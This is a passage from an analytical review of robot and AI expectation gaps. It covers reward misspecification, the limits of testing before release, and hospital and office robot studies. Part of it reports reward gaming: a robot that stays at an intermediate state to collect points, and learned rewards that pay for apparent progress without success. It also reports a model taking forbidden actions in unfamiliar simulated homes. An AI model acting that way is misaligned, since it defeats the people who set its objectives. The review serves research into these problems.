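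Suppose a supervisor believes that the left switch is safe, when in fact the right one is. The supervisor will accept a reward function only if it gives more points for pressing the left switch, but any such function sends the real robot to the unsafe state. A function that favours the right switch would produce the desired result, but the supervisor would reject it. If both switches earn equal points, pressing either is optimal, so one optimal policy violates the supervisor's expectation in both the supervisor's model and the real one.

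The argument works only because the reward function bases points on which switch the robot presses. Suppose it instead gave 1 point for reaching the safe state and 0 for reaching the unsafe one. The robot would press left in the supervisor's model and right in reality, and would end up safe in both. The same reward function would then satisfy the supervisor in both cases, so the example would no longer support the argument.

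It doesn't quite fit the paper's own definitions either. The proof works only if an end state has no state–action pair to reward, which is true if the robot can take no action there. But a state's occupancy is a sum over the actions taken in it, so the safe state's occupancy would then be zero even when the robot reached it. Giving each end state a "wait" action fixes the occupancy, but then a reward for waiting in the safe state solves the supervisor's problem. In their experiments, Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to states alone.

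A different example does support the theorem. Suppose a care robot has ten minutes in which it should check on both Ann and Ben. It passes through their rooms in a fixed order, can stay in each for any length of time, and can't turn back. It earns a points per minute in Ann's room, b points per minute in Ben's, and nothing in the corridor. The second room must earn it more points per minute than the first. Otherwise the robot does at least as well by spending all ten minutes in the first room or, if both numbers are negative, by staying in the corridor. The user thinks Ann's room comes first, so the points look right to the user only if b > a. Ben's room actually comes first, so the points produce the right behaviour only if a > b. No pair of numbers meets both conditions, even though the points are attached to states.

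This conflict also disappears if the state records which rooms the robot has already visited, because a reward for "has seen both" then works in either order. So whether a single reward function can work for both models depends a good deal on what it is allowed to score.

The switches show that a reward can be flawless in its author's model and still be the wrong one to give the robot. They don't support Mechergui and Sreedharan's stronger conclusion that it no longer makes sense to talk about one "true" reward, because "reach the safe state" is a good candidate. By contrast, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) attaches reward only to outcomes and assumes that a true reward exists but is too complex to write down. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) supports the sceptical view by proving that some tasks have no Markov reward function (one that scores only the current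 state and action), even in a single environment.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a closely related problem, in which a robot infers a reward from demonstrations and its actions later come to have different effects. They show that, under certain conditions, a reward learned on states alone still produces the right behaviour after such a change, while a reward involving actions can't be relied on to do so. This supports attaching points to states. But their proof assumes that a true reward on states exists, so it can't establish whether one does.

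### The stated reward as evidence

The theorem was meant partly as an objection to inverse reward design, which *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced as a way to avoid taking a stated reward literally. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice has a robot that must reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on the terrain she has in mind. The robot later meets lava, which she never considered, and the shortest path runs through it.

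Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's reward as an observation about what she wants. A reward is a list of weights, one per feature of a path (such as the number of grass squares). Alice wants the weights w\* but writes w̃, with an environment M̃ in mind. The model says that she is more likely to write weights that produce good results there:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)]).

Here ξ is a path the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃, φ(ξ) is the list of that path's features, and E is the average over such paths. The number β expresses how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that she wanted some set of weights w:

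P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃) × P(w) / Z(w).

φ̃ is the average list of features under her stated reward, P(w) is the robot's prior belief, and Z(w) adds up the first term for every reward she might have written.

If M̃ contains no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever Alice writes. Her choice therefore gives no information about the lava weight, and the robot should remain as unsure about it as before. The robot then samples many sets of weights that fit the evidence and picks the path with the best worst-case score. Some of those sets give lava a large negative weight, so the robot walks around the lava.

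The researchers tested this on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5 percent lava in the test, and counted how often the robot stepped in it. The method worked well when the robot had a sensor for each terrain. It also worked when the robot received only 50 raw numbers for each square and Alice's reward was fitted directly to those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square "target".

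The method also handles the cup example if the robot knows that the user was imagining a world without climbing. The user wrote nothing about standing on tables, so a cautious robot goes around. Even the two switches are less of a problem than the theorem suggests. In another of the 2017 experiments, two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed in the test, and the robot headed for a target on which they still agreed. A robot that considers both "press left" and "reach safety" as possible aims would likewise notice that they conflict, but since no option here satisfies both, it would have to ask.

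The method makes the robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important. The method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. Its successor, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), still assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward.

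### Working out what to ask

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm infers the user's expectations from the reward. It assumes that the robot knows the user's model, that the user has considered every policy that is optimal in that model, and that each expectation is either to visit a state or to avoid one.

The robot computes the best score possible in the user's model. For each state, it then checks whether any policy with that score passes through the state. If one does, the state can't be forbidden, because the user would have foreseen the visit and written a different reward. Any other state may be forbidden. The robot also checks whether any best-scoring policy avoids the state. If none does, the user may be counting on a visit, so the state is a possible goal. These checks are linear programs, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

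Next, the robot switches to its own model and looks for a policy that visits every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If it finds one, it can act without asking. Otherwise, it finds the policy that breaks these provisional rules least and asks about a state where that policy breaks a rule: "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" A yes makes the rule firm, and a no removes it. The robot repeats the search until it finds a policy, establishes that none exists, or runs out of states to ask about.

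In the cup example, being "on the table" is possibly forbidden, and every spot along the seven-step route is a possible goal. The robot can follow that route, so it does so without asking anything. If a laundry basket that the user doesn't know about blocks the way, the robot has to ask whether it may climb on the table. It may also ask whether it needs to visit the spot where the basket is, which would seem odd to a user who just wants a cup. The final search also ignores the original reward, so the robot may choose the slower of two acceptable routes.

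As printed, the program requires each possible goal's occupancy, plus a non-negative allowance for breaking the rule, to be at least zero. This is always true, so the robot would never have to visit any of the possible goals. To fix this, the right-hand side of the constraint should be a small positive number.

The evaluation used five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes with five random versions. In one kind, the robot can use a moving walkway that the user doesn't know about. The program supplied the user's answers from the known truth, so no people took part. One baseline, an earlier query method called minimax-regret querying, solved none of the problems within its 30-minute limit. The other was a modified form of inverse reward design. The averages for the largest grids were as follows.

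| Grid world | Size | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations broken by the modified baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The algorithm is guaranteed to break no expectations if its assumptions hold. However, the comparison is unfair to inverse reward design, because the modified version skipped the core step of the 2017 method, which infers a range of possible rewards. It instead gave possible goals a high reward and possibly forbidden states a negative one, then maximised the total without asking any questions. The results show that asking a few questions works better than guessing from the same lists, but they are little evidence of how the original method would have performed.

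### A plan the robot can't follow

The approach grew out of *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023), in which the user states a goal instead of a reward and also supplies a plan. In one example, the user asks for tea and tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it and take down the good tea leaves. The user wrongly assumes that the robot can climb, which is the reverse of the mistake in the cup example. If the robot ignored the plan and just made tea, it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

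The robot instead simulates the plan in the user's model and looks at what would be true at the end. There is tea, it was made with good leaves, and the ladder has been used. Whatever the user really wants must be among these facts. The robot can't use the ladder, so it asks whether using the ladder matters to the user. If not, the robot looks for its own way to get the good leaves. In ten runs of this example, the program asked 4.2 questions on average.

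Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried 25 standard planning problems, and in 13 of them the robot didn't need to ask any questions. It could bring about everything in the user's imagined outcome, so it didn't need to know which parts mattered. The reduction in questions was smallest in block-stacking problems, where the robot asked 6.4 of 7 possible questions in one case.

Both algorithms assume that the robot knows exactly what the user believes. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, relax this assumption by giving the robot a set of possible user models. In their example, a tourist who doesn't know the city has a metro asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to walk past certain landmarks. The tourist doesn't mention the landmarks because every route they can imagine passes them. The method finds such unavoidable states in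 each possible model, and the robot asks only about those that could change the plan. On 8 × 8 grids this took about 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for asking about every such state, except in the four-rooms world, where it didn't reduce the number of questions. Preparing the questions took over five minutes. These users were simulated too, and Tulli and colleagues name user studies as an immediate next step.

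### When a step on the way becomes the goal

The supervisor gave points for pressing the left switch, which was a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can ruin the result, and that attaching points to states does not prevent this.

The example has three states. The robot spends most of its time in an ordinary state worth nothing. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay put or go on to a goal worth M points, after which it returns to the ordinary state. If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a robot that always moves on earns about 0.97 points per step on average. But suppose the reward's author gives the intermediate state 5 points because it lies on the way to the goal. Under that reward,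 staying there forever earns 5 points per step, while repeatedly finishing the job earns only about 1.03. The robot therefore stays, and by the true reward it gets the worst possible result, losing a point at every step.

This happens when a robot can easily stay in an intermediate state but can't easily return to the goal. Marklund and colleagues cite a game-playing program that had to climb a ladder to get a key. Its learned reward was higher near the key, and it stayed on the top rung. They also prove that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can cause the problem. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they tend to prefer the one that seems more likely to lead to a good outcome. A learning method that treats this as a preference for the clip itself will reward behaviour that seems likely to lead to success, so the robot can earn reward without ever succeeding.

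In the household example, a user might try to help the robot learn by giving it two points for each moment it spends beside the cup. The robot could then earn more by standing there than by bringing the cup back. The penalty that kept it off the table would not prevent this.

### Caution and questions in recent work

Some work from 2026 tries to make robots robust to many possible rewards at once. Liu and colleagues build on *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which observed that strongly optimising an imperfect reward tends to take a system into unfamiliar situations, where the reward no longer tracks what people want. In a traffic simulation, for instance, the trained policy made cars stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Liu and colleagues train a policy against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the stated one, measured over the situations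 that a trusted reference policy visits. Across five simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case results than those trained with the earlier method.

The correlation does not cover situations that the reference policy never visits, so the worst reward there can be arbitrarily low. If the reference policy never climbs onto the table, the robot has every reason to stay off it, but also to avoid anything else that is new, as in the pot-of-gold problem.

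*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses questions to reduce this uncertainty. The robot learns from demonstrations, such as carrying a coffee cup past a laptop. If the demonstrator always holds the cup upright, the robot infers that this matters. If the distance to the laptop varies a lot, the demonstrator may not care about it, or may have been too busy with the cup to pay attention. The demonstrations alone can't distinguish these two explanations, so the robot says it is uncertain about the distance and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind.

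In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's own attempt by 0.016. The effect was consistent but small. The robot's explanation always named the right feature in this study, and the researchers had told participants about all four aims beforehand. The study therefore shows that people can give better demonstrations when the robot names the right feature. The robot's ability to find that feature was tested only in simulation, where its choices worked better than random ones.

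*GIFT* (2026) addresses the same problem by inferring the higher-level intention behind a demonstration and applying it in new settings, so that the robot doesn't rely on surface details. This could reduce the number of questions, but a robot that infers the wrong intention would apply that in new settings too.

### What a home would break

All the grid-world methods need a complete list of states. An 11 × 11 grid has 121 squares to list, but a kitchen has no natural list of states, and "on the table" means something different when the table is laid for dinner. The robot also can't ask about something that its representation leaves out, such as whether a child made a drawing.

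The algorithms also require forbidden states to have an occupancy of exactly zero, meaning the robot has no chance of entering them. But any real arm has some small chance of knocking over a glass. If a broken glass is forbidden, no policy that goes near a glass qualifies, and the robot would have to report that it can't do the job. The definitions allow for a limit such as one in a thousand, but the query algorithm doesn't handle such limits.

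Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the robot has the user's model, and Tulli and colleagues assume that the model is somewhere in a given set. In a home, the robot would have to work out what each person believes about it, and the grandmother who has seen it climb has a different model from the father who hasn't. The robot also has to know whose reward it has been given. It assumes that this person considered every optimal plan, so it treats any foreseeable route they didn't rule out as permitted. This doesn't protect a user who overlooked one of two equally good routes. In an appendix, Mechergui and Sreedharan allow for users who plan less than perfectly, but this enlarges the lists of possible goals and forbidden states, so the robot will tend to ask more questions.

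Most people at home won't write a reward function. They will say "get me a cup", and other software will have to turn that into points or goals, adding assumptions about what they meant. They will also answer questions less reliably than a simulation does. If a robot asks "May I go over the table?" while someone is on the phone, that person may say yes without picturing the plates.

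## Why do tests before release miss these gaps?

A tester will see the household robot climb over a table set for a meal only if somebody thinks to set one. Other unwanted behaviour depends on coincidences that nobody has thought of, so a test will reveal it only if the test runs long enough for those coincidences to happen by chance.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robotaxi does something unwanted once per million miles on average, and the risk is the same for every mile. The chance of driving 300,000 miles without it is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^300,000, or about 0.74, so roughly three out of four tests of that length would miss the behaviour. A fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, would show it about twice a week.

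For a rate of λ events per mile and a test of n miles, the expected number of events is λn and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million miles, testers must drive far enough that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of no events. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3, so they need about 3 million miles without an event. If one event occurs, they need about 4.7 million miles in total. Even a test of 3 million miles would have a 74% chance of missing behaviour that occurs on average once in ten million miles.

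A test fleet of 20 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, would take almost three years to cover 3 million miles, a distance a large commercial fleet covers in days. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, puts their pace at more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a behaviour that occurs once per million miles appears about four times a week.

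Risk often varies from mile to mile, although it is convenient to assume that it doesn't. School buses load children on weekday mornings and afternoons in term time, so 3 million miles driven without incident in July would provide almost no evidence of how a car behaves around those buses.

Waymo's 271 million miles also come from many versions of its software, and each clean mile is evidence mainly about the version that drove it. An update usually leaves most behaviour unchanged, but the one behind the school-bus recall conflicted with an older feature. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new release has introduced a fault that occurs once per million miles. Clean miles on the old release can't rule that fault out, because the old release didn't have it. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls only to 3.8% after 300,000 clean miles on the new release, and to about 0.3% after 3 million.

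Developers can recover some of the old evidence by replaying recorded drives through the new software, but the pedestrians in a recording can't react when the new software drives differently.

### The places and people a test leaves out

Someone must decide where a test takes place and what it includes. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) followed three robots from controlled settings into public spaces between 2023 and 2025. One recommended books in a library, one picked up litter in parks, and one swept a pedestrian underpass. The team deploying each robot proposed how to measure its performance, and a panel of roboticists, psychologists, safety experts and economists refined the proposals.

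For the litter robot's controlled test, panel members scattered a counted number of cigarette butts and bottle caps over 56 square metres of artificial lawn. This gives an exact count of hits and misses, but it also means that every small object on the lawn is rubbish, as the loose paper in the demonstration kitchen was. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that a robot collecting trash in public might pick up somebody's medical supplies or push over a charcoal grill.

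Safety tests can cover an equally narrow range of people. The standard test pieces for checking whether a machine detects a person are cylinders and cones, some made of a black material that reflects about as little light as corduroy trousers. The standards mostly come from industry, so they are based on a healthy working adult who knows the machine's risks, and they cover one person at a time. But a park also has toddlers, groups of friends and people who have never seen the robot before.

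The robot also changes what people do. At the end of each lane, the underpass sweeper turned on the spot and came back, leaving a passage about 60 centimetres wide between itself and the wall. Pedestrians had to squeeze through, wait or walk around, and footage recorded before the robot arrived could not have shown which they would choose. Between four and seven panel members attended even the final public trials, and passers-by probably treat a robot differently when several experts are watching it. The teams also didn't systematically record which software version each robot was running, so nobody can now tell which release a given result came from.

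A simulator can supply far more places than a panel can visit, but its people are simpler than real ones. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates homes in which a general-purpose AI model controls a robot and the household's smart devices, while residents follow scripted activities such as cooking, sleeping, watching television or collapsing. The simulation also pauses until the model responds. The six tested models' median times to switch off a stove or water supply ranged from 5 to 89 seconds of real time, during which a real pan would have kept heating. Adding these delays to a replay changed only one outcome, but the effect can be much larger. In an earlier benchmark of fires and floods, which *HomeLoop* cites, GPT-4 was the strongest agent when the simulation waited for it. When other researchers let the hazards spread during GPT-4's response time, it did worse on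 average than a set of fixed rules.

### How far performance drops

Studies that directly compare simulation with a real robot tend to be small. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) tested a learned policy that takes a robot to a goal described in words, with a "shield" program that overrides unsafe steps. The paper reports 77.1% "certified in simulation" and 61.1% success on the real robot. It attributes the difference to distribution shift, mainly drift in the device that tracks the robot's position and noise in the robot's movements.

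That explanation is plausible, but the size of the drop is very uncertain. The policy succeeded in 11 of 18 real-world attempts, and a policy with a true success rate of 77% would do that badly or worse about one time in ten. The 77% figure also appears to be the share of possible situations in which the method could certify the policy, rather than the share of tasks completed.

Larger experiments are run in simulation and change one thing at a time. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) ran a learned policy named GR00T N1.5 through 80 household episodes, then repeated the same episodes with one change. The policy succeeded in 59 episodes under normal conditions. Changing the lighting made little difference (57 to 61 successes), but turning the camera cut successes to 44 at the second of three settings, and moving the robot's starting position cut them to 53 or 47. A designer might easily have expected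 lighting to matter more and spent the testing budget on it.

ElMallah and colleagues ran their main experiments in one simulated house, then tested one of the models, Gemma 4 31B, in ten others. They kept only the 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted robot could complete, so all of them were feasible. Gemma passed 42.0% of these. It would have passed 60.3% on the same mix of tasks in the original house.

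The kind of mistake also changed, which matters at least as much. When a smoke alarm went off in the original house because a resident was cooking, Gemma left the stove on in both runs, as it should have. In the other homes, it switched the stove off in seven of eight runs. Across all tasks, it took a forbidden action in 15 episodes in the other homes and in none of the main runs. A tester who had seen only the original house would have reported that this robot doesn't interrupt the cook, and buyers would have expected the same in their own homes.

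Robots also fail more often on longer jobs, because a small error can leave the robot in a position its training didn't cover, where another error is more likely. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, lists such compounding errors among the main problems of deployment. Even if errors don't compound, a robot that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a five-step job 90% of the time and a twenty-step job only 67% of the time. *RoboLab* (2026) found that success fell as tasks grew longer and as instructions became vaguer, and a request to "tidy up" is both long and vague.

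Some evidence supports simulation. *LocoManiLab* (2026) tested three policies for humanoid robots on opening a fridge, carrying a cup and handling boxes, and the policies ranked in the same order in physical trials as in simulation. With three policies, the orders would match by chance one time in six. A correct ranking helps in choosing which policy to develop, but it doesn't show a buyer how often the chosen robot will spill the cup. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) takes the sensible position that a simulated score can stand for real performance only once it agrees with real trials.

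### Scoring only the finished task

A test can include the right situation and still miss the problem because it records the wrong thing. In the shield experiment, the robot reached its goal in 61.1% of attempts whether the shield was on or off. Without the shield, it collided with something in 27.8% of them, and with it, in none. A table of success rates would have shown two identical robots. (Zero collisions in 18 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, by the same reasoning as for the robotaxi's clean miles.)

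Similar results are common. ElMallah and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o completed 81.3% of household tasks but only 33.8% safely. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that policies with comparable success rates could differ substantially in how they failed and whether they recovered. Public safety figures also leave out some failures. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which is a very good record, but that figure doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

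Tests before release miss these gaps partly because developers train for what they measure. Sinha and colleagues observe that most large robot models learn to perform tasks well, but their training does not account for how people perceive the behaviour.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap directly in *LIBERO-PeRM*. They took LIBERO, a popular collection of simulated manipulation tasks, and added preferences about how the robot should do each task. The robot receives the preference in plain words alongside the task. If the task is to put a mug on the table, a motion preference concerns the arm's path, such as keeping away from the stove. A skill preference concerns one step, such as picking the mug up by its handle. A user profile is background information that should guide a choice. For example, if the user likes to protect table surfaces, the robot should use a coaster. The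 benchmark has 8 motion preferences, 14 skill preferences and 15 profiles. It has 312 tasks, including some with no preference, for comparison.

Each episode gets two marks. One is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't. The other, d, is 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, depending on how well the robot respected the preference. The success rate is the average of the first mark. The satisfaction score over N episodes is

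SA = (1/N) × Σ (success × d),

so a failed task counts as zero satisfaction, and satisfaction can never exceed success. The space between the two scores shows how much finished work fell short of what the user had asked for.

Li and colleagues tested six vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. None had been trained on these preferences. All figures are percentages.

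| Model | Success, no preference | Success, motion | Satisfaction, motion | Success, skill | Satisfaction, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 24.4 | 100.0 | 25.0 |
| π0-fast | 86.9 | 80.0 | 27.6 | 73.1 | 18.3 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 20.7 | 76.9 | 11.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.0 | 7.3 | 64.1 | 3.2 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.0 | 10.2 | 71.8 | 3.6 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

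The strongest model, π0.5, completed every task that came with a skill preference and scored 25% for satisfaction. It may have followed one preference in four, or every episode may have earned a mark of 1/4. A user would notice whether a robot was right on some days and badly wrong on others or always a bit off, but the averages can't separate the two cases. A mark of 1/4 in every episode seems likelier, because the model's satisfaction is exactly a quarter of its success for both motion and skill.

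For user profiles, the two scores are identical in all six models (19.1% for π0.5). A profile changes which object is correct, so a robot that ignores it also fails the task, and an ordinary success rate would reveal the problem. The paper also reports an overall satisfaction score of 37.9% for π0.5, which can't be an average of the three categories because it is higher than all of them. The separate figures are therefore safer to use.

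A version of π0.5 trained on demonstrations that respected the preferences nearly closed the gap, with 85.0% success and 82.5% satisfaction. This suggests that the models had failed largely because nobody had trained them to respect preferences. When the researchers kept the tasks and preferences but changed the layout of the scene, success fell to 37.5% and satisfaction to 28.4%.

A home could be easier or harder for a robot than the benchmark. It could be easier because some of the benchmark's preferences are odd, such as throwing an object instead of placing it, or rotating it on the way, and people's usual wishes might be easier to follow. Fifteen people did rate the preferences 8.35 out of 10 for plausibility, but that is a small survey. A home could be harder because the benchmark gives the robot the user's preferences, whereas the parents who lost the drawing never mentioned drawings.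 The benchmark also leaves out much of what people care about, because it includes only preferences that a program can score automatically.

### What better tests could fix

Most of these weaknesses have a partial remedy. A scenario library, a set of situations that every release must pass, avoids much of the driving needed to test for rare failures. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles (an invented figure). One violation per million miles is then one in 200 encounters, so about 600 encounters without a violation would give the same assurance as 3 million miles of ordinary driving without one. Testers can stage or simulate 600 encounters before every release. A good library also varies the harmless situations that can look like an emergency. In HomeLoop, the same smoke alarm can be set off by a burning pan, an overheating pan, someone cooking or a faulty sensor.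 It also has 2,100 home layouts, which should make it harder for a robot to score well only because it suits one house.

Changing what testers record is probably the easiest improvement. *MANIGUARD* (2026), for example, sorts every attempt into four classes by whether it succeeded and whether it was safe, and runs matched tests in simulation and on a real robot. Once testers record safety or satisfaction separately from success, developers can train robots to improve it.

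Trials with real users can reveal objections that no designer would have listed, but they usually have too few participants. If one person in ten would object to something a robot does, a trial with 12 people has a 28% chance of including no one who would. A short trial also records people's reactions only while the robot is still new to them.

Staged release continues testing during deployment, starting with a few robots or users and adding more as the record builds up. Waymo starts with a specialist in the car, then lets employees ride without one, and then admits the public. In Dallas it took riders from an interest list in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August. A company can do the same with software. If a new release goes first to 5% of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, it takes 15 weeks to collect 3 million miles. A once-per-million-miles fault would show up about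 three times in that period, compared with 60 times if every car had the release. However, every update then has to wait 15 weeks to reach the whole fleet, including updates that fix something dangerous. People on the street are also still part of a test they didn't agree to.

Waymo's freeway service shows a limit of this approach. The company describes driverless testing on a city's freeways as the last step before it offers those routes to the public. But in November 2026, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. A stretch of road that was clear during testing may be under construction a month later.

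Better tests can therefore catch problems in situations that somebody has thought of, faults common enough to appear in the available test miles, and poor performance on qualities that somebody has decided to score. They can also expose a misspecified objective if a test scenario triggers it. They are much less useful against a coincidence that nobody has imagined, although testers can add a new scenario after each incident.

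Some problems appear only at full scale, like the backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut, which a trial with 50 cars could not have produced. Others are caused by updates or wear after the test. Testing can also show that passengers and pedestrians want different driving styles, but not whose preference the car should follow.

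## How do expectations differ between people and change with use?

Passengers and pedestrians want different things from a robotaxi, partly because only the passengers are riding in it. But people who work in the same building can disagree about a robot just as sharply. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) describes a hospital where some units welcomed an autonomous delivery robot and others resented it. Mutlu and Forlizzi used ethnography, studying people at their ordinary work rather than in an experiment.

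The post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, made the robot part of their routine and social life. In the medical units, it disrupted the work and staff resisted it. Mutlu and Forlizzi trace the difference to patients' needs, which shaped how each unit worked and used its space. Medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions and saw a mismatch between the burden the robot placed on them and the benefit they got from it. The robot also broke down more often in their units because of traffic and clutter in its path.

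*A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010), a short summary of the research, reports that the robot ran at fixed hours and needed somebody to load linen onto it. Oncology staff often had to interrupt their work to take a patient to the operating room, so the robot could arrive when nobody was there to load it. In the post-natal unit, a maintenance worker who didn't transport patients was always around to do so.

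The hospital used the same robot in both places, so a test of the robot alone could not have predicted the result. But the units differed in patients, workload and layout, so a study of one hospital can't separate these causes. A more flexible timetable might have helped oncology with the linen, but it would not have reduced the clutter.

### Robots in a Danish basement

Such disagreements don't necessarily go away with time. In 2016, a medium-sized Danish hospital installed mobile robots to haul heavy carts of cutlery through its basement for the kitchen staff. For *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (2021), Tornbjerg and Kanstrup interviewed 26 employees there in May 2020, 16 of them kitchen staff, and watched two of the robots at work.

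The basement corridors had one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for the porters' trucks, and staff were unsure which one the robots belonged in. The hospital and the robots' developers had painted extra lanes at the junctions, marked with the product name, MiR. The paint led staff to expect the robots to stay in these lanes, but it did not change the robots' policy. The robots often drove down the middle because they had to steer around people, trucks and boxes on the floor.

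When a robot came too close to a person or an object, it stopped to avoid doing harm. Staff who didn't know the reason saw only a robot blocking a narrow corridor. If somebody had left a box in the way, the robot might wait there until its battery ran down. Eight of the 16 kitchen workers had gone back to doing some of the robots' jobs themselves. A tablet showed them where each robot was, but not what it was doing.

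The porters gained nothing from the robots and had to move slowly behind them. Some switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. This made the robots even less reliable for the kitchen staff, who couldn't tell whether a robot was late because of a technical fault or because an angry porter had interfered with it. The porters' objection was normative, but it caused a predictive gap for the kitchen staff.

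Tornbjerg and Kanstrup think a pilot might have revealed these problems, but the hospital didn't run one. A pilot would probably have exposed the trouble with the lanes within days, but sabotage might have taken longer to appear because it grew out of repeated irritation.

A care home has even more groups with a stake in one robot. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, point out that the robot is usually meant to benefit older residents, but staff often handle the alerts and the data. Clinicians may want detailed records where residents want strict limits on recording. Staff may value automation that saves time, while families put human contact first. This October 2026 review is mainly technical, so it identifies the conflicts without measuring how common they are.

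People may expect different things of the same robot in a care home and a private home. Care homes have staff on site who can reset a robot, but the staff rotate, so there may always be someone on shift who is new to it. In a private home, a stuck robot may have to wait for a relative's next visit. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that users be able to see and undo personal adjustments, such as how close the robot comes. That works well for a robot with one owner, but in a shared corridor, a robot set to keep well back for one frail resident will be slow to get past everyone else.

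They also want evaluations to measure false alarms per day, recovery time after faults, and staff workload. In the Danish basement, counting finished deliveries would have missed much of the problem, because kitchen staff were making some of those deliveries. Measuring workload would have been more likely to catch it.

### What repeated visits brought out in an office

*Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2012) followed 21 people through repeated meetings with Snackbot, a talking robot that delivered snacks on one floor of a university computer science building from February to June 2011. Each participant could use the service for two months. They met the robot nine times on average, for about a minute each time. A hidden operator chose the robot's lines from prepared scripts.

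Participants had expected Snackbot to be something like a cart that dropped off snacks. They said their excitement at getting a talking robot wore off after two or three visits, which is about when a short trial would have ended. The researchers were surprised that people later began to copy the conversations they overheard others having with the robot. One woman, who had told it "Snackbot, go away", became more polite after hearing a colleague say a polite goodbye. Another participant told the robot that someone would probably program its choices for it, and an officemate complained that this had made Snackbot feel bad. On the next visit, the participant apologised to it.

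People in one corridor came to expect fairness from a snack-delivery robot. They decided that it had a crush on a colleague because it always visited her first. Its route alone determined the order, and recordings showed that it spoke no more to her than to anyone else. The colleague was herself a little jealous of another woman, whom the robot had praised for always being in her office. Whoever set the route had no reason to think about favouritism, and nobody would have mentioned it in a survey on the first day.

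Some expectations grew until the robot could no longer meet them. One participant believed it could recognise people until she saw it talking to a closed door. Such mistakes were most disappointing to people who had formed some connection with the robot. For them, the gap between expectation and performance appeared late, even if the robot performed no worse than in its first week. Five of the 21 participants, including one who called the robot "an ATM that dispenses snacks", never formed a connection.

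The study's measurements are weaker evidence than its anecdotes. The share of participants who called the robot a friend or spoke of "us" rose from 13% in the first four meetings to 25% in later ones. Lee and colleagues also write that people smiled more and grabbed snacks early less often, but their reported averages for both measures show the opposite. Another workplace might develop quite different habits, since the snacks in this study were free, half the participants heard remarks tailored to their own history with the robot, and the building was full of computer scientists.

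### When the novelty wears off

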